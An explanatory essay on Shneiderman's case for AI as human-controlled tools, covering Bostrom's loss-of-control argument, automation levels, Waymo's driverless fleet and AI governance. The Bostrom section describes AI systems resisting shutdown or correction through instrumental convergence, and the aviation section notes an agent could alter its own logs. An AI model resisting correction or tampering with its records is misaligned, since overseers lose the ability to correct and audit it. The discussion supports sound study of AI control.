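# Ben Shneiderman's case for AI as a tool under human control, and the reply that competition rewards autonomy

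## The dispute between tools and agents

Ben Shneiderman is an American computer scientist at the University of Maryland, where he was founding director of the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory from 1983 to 2000. He studies user interfaces, the displays, controls and feedback through which people operate computers. In recent years he has argued for human-centered AI, which is designed to amplify people's abilities while leaving them in control and responsible. He contrasts this with the development of autonomous agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human direction. He does not oppose AI. When the New York Times profiled him in 2020, he objected to the label "critic of AI" and said he preferred to offer positive visions of design, according to the University of Maryland's *Shneiderman Proposes Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*.

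Many people who worry about advanced AI expect developers to build autonomous agents. They think some of these agents may become superintelligent (far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), and that the main danger lies in the goals such systems pursue. Shneiderman thinks this view misdirects both design and the debate about risk. His reasons go back to work on much simpler software.

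### Direct manipulation

In the early 1980s most people controlled a computer by typing commands. Users were enthusiastic about a few programs, including full-page text editors, the spreadsheet VisiCalc and arcade games, in a way they seldom were about office software. Shneiderman's 1983 paper *Direct Manipulation* tried to explain why. His favourite example was driving. To go left, a driver turns the wheel left, watches the scene change and adjusts. Much office software, he wrote, worked as if the driver had to type a command to turn 30 degrees and then another to check the car's position. He also cited a comparison in which people took about half as long with a full-page editor as with one that handled one line at a time.

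In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (1997), Shneiderman reduced direct manipulation to three principles. The objects and actions of interest stay visible. The user points, drags or presses labelled buttons instead of composing commands. Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and its effect shows immediately. A user who can see every result and undo it loses little by making a mistake, and the software does not need to infer what the user meant.

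Shneiderman's case for human control allows automation. One of his 1983 examples is an industrial robot whose operator guides its "hand" through a paint job once, after which a computer repeats the motions unaided. The operator specified the behaviour and knows what the robot will do.

When software acts on a guess about what its users want, users no longer know what it will do. Suppose a program rearranges its menus because it has classified the user as an expert. The user has to stop, work out what changed, and wonder what will change next and how to get the old menus back. Asking permission first would avoid the surprise but interrupt the user. Shneiderman also complained that advocates of agents usually avoided the question of who is responsible for failures, and that their designs rarely let users monitor what the agent was doing.

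Shneiderman's evidence for the complaint about surprise was fairly thin. He pointed to pilots who disengage automatic systems, and to Eager, a program that offered to finish repetitive tasks. Its designer had tested it on seven people. The results were encouraging on two tasks, but the method was hard to extend to others. The complaint also depends on how often the software guesses wrong, so it should weaken as the guesses improve. The worry about responsibility doesn't depend on the software's accuracy, and it became central to his later work.

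### Artificial intelligence and intelligence augmentation

Shneiderman joined an argument that began before personal computers existed. The technology journalist John Markoff (2024), in *Two computer scientists, two visions*, traces it to two laboratories near Stanford University in the early 1960s, both with Pentagon funding. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", hoped to build, within a decade, a machine with all the physical and mental capabilities of a human. Douglas Engelbart wanted to extend people's capabilities instead, an aim that became known as intelligence augmentation. Two research communities grew out of these laboratories, and Markoff said in Robohub's *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016) that they "don't really speak to each other".

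Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined his aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and derive solutions. He imagined an architect at a three-foot screen, designing a building on a steep hillside with the help of a computer he calls his "clerk". The architect enters walls and floors, watches the building take shape, and revises it. The clerk calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. A clerk is a subordinate who acts on instructions, but the way the architect works with this one is close to direct manipulation. A recent review, *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), treats Shneiderman as the most forceful modern exponent of Engelbart's vision.

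Advocates of augmentation have not always claimed that people would stay ahead of machines. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people set the goals and judge the results while computers do the routine work between decisions. He had kept a log of his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding data, calculating and plotting graphs. Yet he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he proposed the partnership for the interim, which he supposed might last 10 years or 500.

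Shneiderman's programme, unlike Licklider's, has no end date, so it makes a stronger claim and needs more support. He also considers the dispute between tools and agents settled. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, likened it to arguing about iron horses versus horses, since designers can put AI algorithms behind interfaces that people control. Markoff's history suggests the dispute is less settled, because technologies that extend people's abilities can also displace them, whichever camp built them.

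### The 1997 debate with Pattie Maes

Pattie Maes, who founded the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory, debated Shneiderman at two conferences in early 1997. The organisers of the second, CHI 97 (1997), described his side as believing that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. The excerpts published as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) are still worth reading because the two speakers agreed on so much.

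Maes defined a software agent as a program that knows its user's habits, takes initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as the user's interests change. She argued that people would eventually have to delegate because the web was too large, changeable and disorganised to lay out on a screen, new users had no training, and everyone had too much to keep track of. Kasbah, one of her group's systems, let a user tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD within two months, asking $12 and accepting no less than $9, and the agent then did the haggling. She answered the objection that this meant giving up control by saying that she also gave up some control to her car mechanic and didn't mind. She would not want to repair the engine herself, even with a perfect interface for doing it.

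Shneiderman, who had spoken first, built his case on demonstrations. One display plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days they had waited for a decision on treatment. His team first took some odd lines in the plot for a bug, but they turned out to be drug arrests, all from one county on one day. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. This is a good argument for showing people their data but a weaker one against delegation, since Maes was talking about chores that her users did not want to look at.

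Both made concessions. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary, said that users "must never feel out of control", and preferred to avoid the terms "intelligent agents" and "autonomous agents". She said her group chose applications where errors would do little harm, because it would be very hard to make agents that always did the right thing. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts. He said adaptation could be useful below the surface, as in a car engine that adjusts itself to the temperature, provided that what the user sees stays predictable. He praised Firefly, the film and music recommender that Maes had helped to found, though he said he couldn't find any agents on its website.

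After these concessions, an audience member asked Shneiderman whether allowing a system to do anything autonomous or unexpected was already a step towards agents. Shneiderman said that he favoured automation that preserved users' control and responsibility, but admitted that he was "sort of not answering your question", because he did not want to use its terms. Asked what he disliked about agents, he said that the notion limited designers' imagination, drew attention away from the interface and undermined human responsibility. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but saw this as a problem with software in general, not with agents in particular. Shneiderman never gave a test for telling a highly automated tool from an agent, and his later case also lacks one.

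His tone hardened afterwards. Looking back on the debates, Shneiderman (2021) granted that both views had value but warned that a vision of design that starts from machine autonomy is dangerous for people, societies and the environment. He cited stock-market flash crashes, fatal accidents with self-driving cars and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The dispute has returned with agents built on language models. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes these agents as a renewed form of the software Maes advocated, and reports a study of real users that found usability barriers that limit delegation and oversight.

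### The argument for loss of control

In 1997 a bad agent was one that fetched the wrong web page. Neither speaker discussed software that is very good at its task and that nobody can stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that possibility the subject of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which remains a standard source for the view that the main danger of advanced AI comes from capable systems acting on goals that people did not intend and cannot correct. In outline the argument runs:

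1. AI becomes very capable, eventually exceeding people in nearly all cognitive tasks.
2. Developers build such systems to pursue goals, choosing their own actions along the way.
3. The goals differ from what people intended. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so making a system cleverer does not by itself make its goals better.
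4. Most goals give a reason to keep resources and avoid correction. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. A system built to produce as many paperclips as possible will produce fewer if someone switches it off or rewrites its goal, so actions that prevent this score well by the system's own measure.
5. A system far more capable than its operators could carry out such actions successfully, so people may lose control, perhaps permanently.

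The conclusion is hedged. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, states it as the thesis that a superintelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of one. None of the five steps requires malice, consciousness or a human-like mind, which makes the argument harder to dismiss than its film versions.

The argument has weaknesses. Orthogonality establishes that capability and bad goals can go together, but not that they probably will. Step 4 is most convincing for open-ended goals. The Kasbah agent, with one CD to sell, a minimum price and a deadline, would gain very little from acquiring more resources or running beyond its two months. The argument therefore depends heavily on step 2, which concerns what kind of system people choose to build and how much they leave to it.

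### Shneiderman's case as premises

Shneiderman writes as a designer, and his argument is spread across several texts. It has three premises and a conclusion, and each bears on one step in Bostrom's argument.

1. High automation does not require low human control. Automation here means the share of a task that the machine carries out by itself. Control means a person's ability to set the goal, see what the system is doing, and change, stop or reverse it. Shneiderman treats these as separate dimensions, so that a design can have plenty of both. The target is step 5: if he is right, growing capability need not cost people their control.
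2. Computers are unlike people, and only people bear responsibility. The first half is meant to block step 1. Shneiderman rejects the idea that autonomous machines can exceed "any meaningful notion of human intelligence, creativity, and responsibility". The second half gives designers a reason to keep operators informed, and so supports the first premise.
3. The words "agent" and "teammate" lead to worse designs. This is aimed at step 2. On Shneiderman's account, designers who stop thinking of computers as teammates are more likely to exploit what computers do well, such as fast algorithms and rich displays, in the service of a person who directs them.
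4. So developers should build AI as tools, and institutions should govern it as tools. This too is aimed at step 2. If nobody builds systems that pursue open-ended goals on their own, steps 3 and 4 have nothing to work on. Shneiderman (2022), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a web page introducing his book on the subject, predicts that the approach will reduce the prospects for "out-of-control technologies".

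The second premise looks like the weakest reply to Bostrom. Its claim about the limits of machines relies on cases such as Google Flu Trends, which stopped predicting outbreaks well as people changed how they searched, and a Tesla that drove into a white truck. Those failures don't show that later systems will have the same limits. Its claim about responsibility could be correct without keeping anyone safe, because an operator can be responsible for a system they can no longer stop. None of the four claims directly addresses step 3. Shneiderman wants people to keep setting machines' goals, and he doesn't argue that those goals would turn out well otherwise.

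The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the first premise. It is attractive only if tools can deliver most of what developers hope to get from agents, and it protects people only if developers who could gain by giving a system more autonomy choose not to.

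## Human control and automation as separate dimensions

Shneiderman's first premise is a response to a scale of automation that engineers have used since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set it out while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. Its ten levels run from human control to computer control, so each increase in automation reduces the person's control. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a set time. From level 7 up it acts first and reports less and less, until at level 10 it acts without involving the person at all.

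The Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for cars follow the same pattern. At level 0 the driver does all the work, and at level 1 the car handles one function, such as steering or speed. At level 2 the car handles both, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3 the driver may stop watching in some conditions but must take over on request. Level 4 cars drive themselves without supervision in certain areas and conditions. Level 5 cars, which do not exist yet, would do so everywhere.

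In his 2020 paper, Shneiderman calls the ten-level list "mind-limiting" and admits that he had used the same one-dimensional picture in one of his own textbooks. He objects that designers who think along one line consider only how much control to give up. Sheridan himself later remarked, with some concern, that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

Shneiderman's premise that human control and automation are separate dimensions is plausible because ordinary tasks contain many decisions. A single scale, on which more automation means less control, is hard to fault for any one decision, since the photographer doesn't set the aperture if the camera does. But taking a picture involves many decisions, and the photographer can leave most of them to the camera and keep the ones that matter to them. A phone camera adjusts aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, while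 the photographer previews the picture and decides what to photograph and when. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the photographer can correct it by tapping the screen.

### The two-axis chart

Shneiderman therefore replaces the line with a chart. Automation runs from low to high along one axis and human control along the other, which gives four combinations.

| | Low automation | High automation |
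|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano, baking | Digital cameras, thermostats, dishwashers |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers, defensive weapons |

Shneiderman recommends high automation with high human control for complex, poorly understood tasks whose circumstances vary, but not for everything. People ride bicycles and play the piano partly for the pleasure of getting better at it, and automation would spoil that.

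The placements on the chart are less firm than they look. Shneiderman groups anti-lock brakes with airbags as devices that leave no time for human control, but later in the same paper he includes anti-lock brakes among his examples of automation that gives people better control. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the driver decides when to brake and the software decides from moment to moment how hard to brake each wheel. Whether the driver has a lot of control depends on which of these decisions one considers.

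Shneiderman marks two regions of the chart as dangerous. His main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. MCAS relied on a single sensor. According to Shneiderman, the designers of MCAS believed that it could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. Two of the aircraft crashed. The example supports his premise quite well, because telling pilots that the software existed and how to switch it off would have made it far easier to control without making it any less automatic.

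Excessive human control is dangerous because people make deadly mistakes. Shneiderman approves of devices that stop a drunk driver from starting the car, train systems that prevent drivers from taking curves too fast, and the interlock that blocks a jet's reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. All of these use automation to take control away from people, so human control and automation are not fully independent dimensions, even on his own account.

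### The pain pump

The paper's most detailed example is a device that gives pain medication to patients who have had surgery or have severe cancer. Shneiderman describes four designs for it.

A pain-relief device with low automation and low human control is a drip bag that delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals. With more automation but still little control, the device sets the doses automatically, varying them with the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. However, the sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels.

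A design with high control and low automation has a trigger that the patient squeezes for more medication. To prevent overdoses, an interlock blocks further doses for a lockout period, typically 6 to 10 minutes, and caps the total over 1 to 4 hours. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger but adds sensors and machine learning to set a dose suited to the patient and the disease. The patient can also find out why the device limits the medication. A hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps, handles failures and reviews the records.

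The trigger is a good argument for human control, since the patient knows something that the machine needs and can't measure. But in the preferred design the software chooses the size of the dose, whereas a patient with the simpler trigger could choose it within limits. The patient gives up some control over the amount, and staff in another room gain some. Whether this design has high human control depends partly on whose control one considers.

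### Design rules and concessions

Shneiderman has a set of rules for keeping people in control of automated systems, which he names the "Prometheus Principles". Two of them carry over from direct manipulation: objects stay visible, and actions are quick, small and reversible. The other four are:

- Interfaces should be consistent, so that users can work out what they want, express it and change their minds.
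- Every user action should get informative feedback.
- Indicators should show how far the machine has got.
- A report should confirm when the job is complete.

Progress indicators and completion reports matter more when a machine keeps working after the user stops operating it. A dishwasher fits the rules because its owner chooses a programme, leaves the rest to sensors and timers, and can still stop it to add a plate.

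Shneiderman accepts low human control for devices that have to act too fast for anyone to intervene, such as airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons, provided that developers design and test them with extreme care and monitor them in use. He also concedes that effective and proven designs can move towards more automation and less supervision.

These concessions are sensible, but they make the premise weaker than it first seems. How much control people should keep now depends on how fast the task is and how well the system has performed, and both can change. A company selling a highly autonomous agent could accept the whole framework and argue that its product's record justified less supervision. Shneiderman doesn't say how much evidence would be enough.

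### Setting the goal without choosing the steps

An elevator passenger chooses only a floor, yet Shneiderman convincingly presents the elevator as a success for human control. The button lights up, a display shows the car's progress, the doors open only at a floor, and firefighters have an override. The passenger has no say over the motor or which car comes, but has no reason to want one. There is more or less one way to reach the seventh floor, so choosing the floor settles everything the passenger cares about.

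That stops being true when the goal leaves important choices open. Suppose a manager asks an agent to cut the company's spending on software and goes out for the afternoon. The agent might cancel subscriptions, including one the payroll department can't do without, write to suppliers and close accounts. The manager set the goal and can read a record of what the agent did, though it may run to thousands of entries. They can stop the agent only if they notice something wrong, and they can't unsend the letters. Each part of control is weaker than in the elevator.

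The Prometheus Principles would help here. The agent could display its plan, work in small steps and ask before doing anything irreversible. But if it asks before every step, the manager is back at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale and has to spend the afternoon reviewing. The design works only if its designers can predict which decisions the manager will want to make. Camera makers can do this because people have been taking photographs for a long time and mostly want the same things from a camera. Such predictions are much harder to make for a system that accepts any request.

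Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, the opening chapter of a handbook sympathetic to Shneiderman's programme, gives another reason for doubt. Xu classes elevators and washing machines as automation without AI because their behaviour is fixed and predictable, and puts chatbots and automated vehicles in a separate category because they learn and their behaviour can be uncertain. If Xu is right, two of Shneiderman's main examples differ from AI in the respects that matter for control. Xu still requires designers to keep people in ultimate authority over AI systems, but success with elevators isn't much evidence that designers can do this for agents.

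### Attention, skill and measurement

A level 2 car steers and manages its speed, and the driver can take over at any moment. In principle, this makes it a good example of high automation with high control. But supervising the car is monotonous and tires drivers' attention, and many drivers trust the system too much, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body.

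Shneiderman acknowledges this problem. He discusses a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and reports the criticism that the name "Autopilot" may encourage drivers to relax. Better names and firmer warnings might help a little. Near the end of the paper, he says difficult questions remain about how people can stay vigilant when they seldom have to act, and about the loss of skills they may need when automation fails. Xu lists much the same problems among the limitations of AI.

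This seems a more serious problem for the premise than Shneiderman allows. A designer can give a person every control needed to take over and still leave them unable to do it well, because they have stopped watching or are out of practice. Having the controls doesn't depend on the level of automation, but the ability to use them in time tends to fall as automation rises. The premise is supposed to show that people can stay in charge of very capable systems, which requires both the controls and the ability to use them.

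The framework is also hard to check because there is no agreed way to measure either dimension. Shneiderman names objective measures as an important direction for research. Without them, even the framework's supporters place the same product differently. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* endorses his view that the trade-off between control and automation is a false dichotomy, but it puts a word processor's spell-checker at low automation and low control, while Shneiderman cites spell checking as automation designed to preserve users' control. A review of educational software, *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (2023), adds that features of a single system can have different levels of control and automation, so a whole product may not have a single place on the chart.

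Guest (2026), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, objects to the term itself, arguing that all AI involves human thinking, whatever its designers intend. For Guest, the useful question is whether a technology enhances people's cognitive labour, harmlessly replaces it or harmfully displaces it. The chart doesn't show which of these occurs. For example, the automatic elevator gave passengers control through buttons, but it also eliminated the elevator operator's job.

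### Driverless taxis

Cars are the best test of the premise because Shneiderman made predictions about them. In 2020 he wrote that the idea of full car autonomy was "productively giving way to a human-centered approach". He thought that cars in which passengers could read or sleep might not arrive within the next decade. His chart showed the self-driving cars of 2020 as having high automation but inadequate human control, and set a goal of high levels of both for 2040.

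He was too pessimistic about what was possible. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix that same year. By November 2026, its level 4 cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

They are also safer than human drivers on the streets where they mostly operate. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death (roughly 3 instead of 58). In an independent study of about 50 million miles driven up to 2024, IIHS found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. It also found 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police overall, though 4 per cent more in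 Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and both studies use ordinary human drivers as the standard, including tired and drunk ones in cars of every age. Shneiderman's alternative was a human driver with automatic braking, collision avoidance and perhaps a breathalyser, and neither study shows that a driverless car is safer than that. They do show that a system can handle a complex and variable task safely with very little human control over each journey, which counts against the view that such tasks need a high level of human control.

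One reply is that control has moved out of the car. Shneiderman expected regional centres to take over more of the supervision from drivers. Like air-traffic controllers, they would manage thousands of cars, track near misses and adjust speeds for the weather. Waymo's remote staff do a different job. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they answer questions from the driving software, which can reject their answers, and that they don't continuously monitor the cars. About 70 of them were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which together drove over four million miles a week, or around 340 miles for each hour a remote worker spent on duty. Only a specialised team in the United States could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

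How much the cars rely on this help is unknown. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the senator asked seven companies how often remote staff step in, and all of them refused to say. The remote centres fit the roboticist Robin Murphy's rule, which Shneiderman quotes, that robots always fall short of the autonomy their makers aimed for and that this exposes a lack of ways to coordinate with people. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that because of the people behind the scenes "it is not autonomous driving".

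Having a person to ask doesn't always make a self-driving car safer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent its remote staff a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car, which had responded correctly until then, drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. There was no collision. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus. A remote worker who answers one question about a scene without having followed the journey is poorly placed to exercise control.

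Shneiderman's caution has held up well on some other points. He thought cars would struggle with special cases such as construction zones and directions from the police. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco, and in another incident a car tried to get around police who were slowing traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after similar trouble in May, and Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway rides nationwide. It later issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but the hand-signal problem still had no fix at the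 end of the month.

In November, regulators and managers saw from the incidents what the cars were doing wrong and took them off the freeways within days. Since 2026, California has also let local emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area, under rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. People can therefore control a fleet even when each trip is almost completely automated, which supports Shneiderman's premise better than the camera or the elevator does. But this control worked on cars that made their mistakes in public and did nothing to avoid being withdrawn, while Bostrom's argument concerns systems that would have reasons to hide their mistakes and to resist.

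## The case against treating AI as an autonomous agent

Shneiderman believes that only people have goals and intentions, so he would not accept that a machine can have reasons to hide its mistakes or to resist anything. He argues that calling a computer an agent or a teammate misleads its designers and obscures who is responsible for what it does. He developed this case in a 2021 essay for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, in his book *Human-Centered AI* (2022) and in a long series of notes to a mailing list.

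### Four pairs of metaphors

The book sets out four pairs of metaphors for AI systems. In each pair, Shneiderman prefers one metaphor and argues against the other, though the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) remarks that the pairs overlap considerably.

| Metaphor he argues against | Metaphor he prefers | Example of the preferred kind |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agent, which thinks like a person | Supertool, which a person directs and which lets them do what they could not do alone | A music recommender with sliders for the listener |
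| Teammate, which behaves like a cooperative colleague | Tele-bot, which a person operates from a distance | A surgical device or a drone |
| Assured autonomy, in which a system runs safely by itself | Control centre, from which people supervise automated equipment | The control rooms for NASA's Mars rovers |
| Social robot, with a human-like appearance and conversation | Active appliance, which does a job without imitating anyone | A dishwasher built into a dining table |

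In his 2021 essay, Shneiderman considers how AI might help older people at home. A designer who starts from the idea of a helper might build a robot that clears the table and loads an ordinary dishwasher. Shneiderman would instead put a small dishwasher in or beside the table, so that the person could slide the plates in. He thinks this would preserve the person's agency, which the robot would erode. He also suggests using algorithms to match older people with the volunteers who deliver their meals, because the visit matters as well as the food.

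Treating AI as a tool is good design thinking. A designer who asks what should happen to the dirty plates, instead of how a butler would wash them, may end up with a dishwasher, which could be cheaper and more reliable than a robot with arms. The approach is less helpful to someone who cannot lift a plate into the dishwasher.

### Human-likeness and autonomy

Shneiderman explained more fully why the metaphors matter in *On AI Anthropomorphism*, a 2023 exchange with Michael Muller, another researcher in human-computer interaction. He quoted the historian Lewis Mumford, who thought the least effective machines were realistic imitations of people or animals. Effective inventions such as wheels and jet engines owe little to anatomy. Shneiderman's modern example was Elon Musk's insistence that Tesla's cars could rely on cameras because human drivers rely on their eyes. He called this a "deadly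 design mistake" because it ruled out radar and lidar, which measure distance directly.

The Tesla case supports the claim that copying people can produce worse machines, but it is much weaker evidence against autonomy. Waymo's cars use radar and lidar, don't resemble a human driver, and drive with less human control than a Tesla whose driver has to watch the road. A designer can reject every human-like feature and still build a highly autonomous system. Shneiderman's pairs conflate imitating people with autonomy, because the metaphors he dislikes suggest both a human manner and independence.

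*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the dispute, reports a related objection from critics of his view, that advocates of tools confuse "teammates of humans" with "human teammates". A system might share a task with people, each adjusting to what the other does, without resembling a person. Muller gave the example of a sheepdog, which works with a shepherd at a distance but is clearly not a human teammate.

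Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, debated with Shneiderman by email whether people and AI should be treated as teammates. She agreed that he had made a good case against it and that the technology of the time failed to deliver any "teammate" qualities. But she asked whether teaming with AI might become possible or desirable in future, and what capabilities it would need. Shneiderman replied that computers have little in common with people. He thought that talk of supertools "may be more likely to steer designers" towards what computers do distinctively well. He included both sides in *On the occasion of the 100th Note on "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence"*, a 2023 retrospective on the mailing list.

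Endsley's answer depends on what AI systems can do, so it could change as they improve. Shneiderman's answer rests on a difference in kind, so better AI wouldn't overturn it, but his argument also can't be used to predict how better AI will behave. His "may be" is about the right level of confidence for the effect on designers. A comparison of design teams working with different metaphors would be much stronger evidence than a list of good and bad products.

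### Who answers for the machine

The argument about responsibility is easier to defend. Shneiderman objected when ChatGPT refused a request with the words "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you." He wanted a message stating that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. His wording tells users which company made the decision, so they know where to complain. He has not softened his view since then, and FlowingData quotes a New York Times report in which he calls the desire to make machines seem human a "zombie idea".

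Muller replied that his team had built a programming assistant with a personality and that none of its users was confused about what it was. They saw it as a "smart toaster", though a very helpful one. Shneiderman acknowledged that the success of Alexa and Siri, which also call themselves "I", supported Muller's view. So a chatbot's use of "I" may not deceive many people. Shneiderman's point about responsibility still holds, because a user can know that a chatbot is a machine without knowing who decided what it would refuse to do.

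In the 2021 essay, Shneiderman concludes from this argument that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do, "because they, not the machines, are responsible". He applies this most strictly to the armed forces, where responsibility follows a chain of command, and says that no weapon should be fully autonomous, even where the case for autonomy in defence is strong. A year earlier, he had listed defensive weapons among the devices that may need to act with little human control.

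But calling AI a tool doesn't settle who is responsible. In the exchange about pronouns, Shneiderman points to the company that built the system, but when he discusses interfaces, he often says the user should feel responsible for the results. If the agent told to cut software spending cancels the payroll department's subscription, the manager who gave the instruction, the firm that sold the agent and the laboratory that trained the model could blame one another. A vendor might even welcome the word "tool", since people usually blame the person using a tool before they blame the tool.

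### Governing AI like aviation

Shneiderman's answer is to spread responsibility across institutions. His recommendations, which the University of Maryland (2020) lists in numbered form, work at three levels, each tied to one of his design aims:

- Engineering teams make systems *reliable* by testing them, checking for bias, building interfaces that explain decisions, and keeping audit trails (records of what the system did).
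- Managers make organisations *safe* by committing themselves to safety, hiring and training for it, reporting failures and near misses, and setting up internal review boards.
- Outsiders make an industry *trustworthy*. Governments regulate it, accounting firms audit it and insurers compensate people for failures.

Civil aviation is the model for much of this. In a 2021 article for Communications of the ACM, Shneiderman called for a "flight data recorder for every robot", so that investigators could work out what went wrong. He also wants AI companies to learn from the schemes through which American pilots report near misses and doctors report the side effects of drugs. A later paper he co-wrote, summarised in UMIACS's *How Can We Make AI Safe?*, adds risk assessments to identify threats in advance and independent auditors to enforce safety requirements in different jurisdictions.

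The HFES reviewer complained that the book's material on accident investigation had little unique relevance to AI. That could count in favor of Shneiderman's proposals, which would be worth adopting even if he were wrong about everything else. Investigators can study a crash without deciding whether the autopilot has a mind, and an insurer can charge more for a risky product without a theory of intelligence.

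Aviation became safe largely by learning from accidents, though, and this method works only if people are still able to learn after an accident. It also requires accurate records. An aircraft does not influence its flight recorder, but a software agent with access to its own logs might be able to alter them. Auditors would have to keep the logs out of the agent's reach, which is harder than simply recording what it does.

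### The pause letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The letter also called for new regulators, certification, tracking of large computing resources, and liability for harm caused by AI.

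Much of this resembles Shneiderman's own programme, but the language differs. The letter warned of a race to build "ever more powerful digital minds" and asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace them. It also said that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control" these systems. Shneiderman had called for comprehensible, predictable and controllable interfaces in the title of his 1997 paper, so he could share nearly all of this complaint while rejecting the letter's description of the machines as minds.

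Shneiderman appears to have signed the open letter calling for a six-month AI pause. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), then students at MIT, surveyed early signatories. They thank Shneiderman among their contributors, cite him for the phrase "importance to go public", and identify only one person they spoke to, someone else, as a non-signatory. This is good evidence that he signed the letter, but little evidence of what he thought of the text. Most of the signatories they heard from had little hope of a six-month pause, and one, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line".

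In the second part of his retrospective, his 101st note to the mailing list, Shneiderman found ChatGPT impressive as a supertool but thought it needed stronger protection against fabrications and abusive language. He then wrote that he had "sided with those who sought to pause dissemination, while continuing development". It would be a mistake to read this remark as his verdict on the letter's proposal. He doesn't mention the letter in the note, and he was describing a discussion of ChatGPT that began in his 83rd note, before the notes about his New Year's resolution for 2023 and therefore well before the letter.

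The two proposals are almost opposites. The letter would have halted the training of more powerful systems and left existing products on sale, as Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) confirmed. Shneiderman's note would have restricted the product and let the laboratories continue developing it. Each makes sense given what its author feared. If the harm comes from people relying on a chatbot that makes things up, restricting access until it improves is enough. But a system that its own developers can't control endangers them before they release anything.

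The same disagreement extends to learning from accidents. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that developers normally release something, see what goes well or badly, and revise it. He thought that with AI there might be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right". Shneiderman's programme deals well with failures that people can investigate afterwards, but Rosman was worried about one that they might not get to investigate.

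### A control panel for ChatGPT

Shneiderman returned to the subject of AI agents in March 2026, in a keynote at a conference on how people search for information. Ryen White, a researcher at Microsoft, had argued that agents would break large tasks into smaller ones for users, and had then written a paper with the information scientist Chirag Shah about how such agents should develop. Before the conference, Shneiderman told Shah that people have "agency, goals, intentions, desires, and abilities", while any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". He thought the word "agent" caused many misconceptions.

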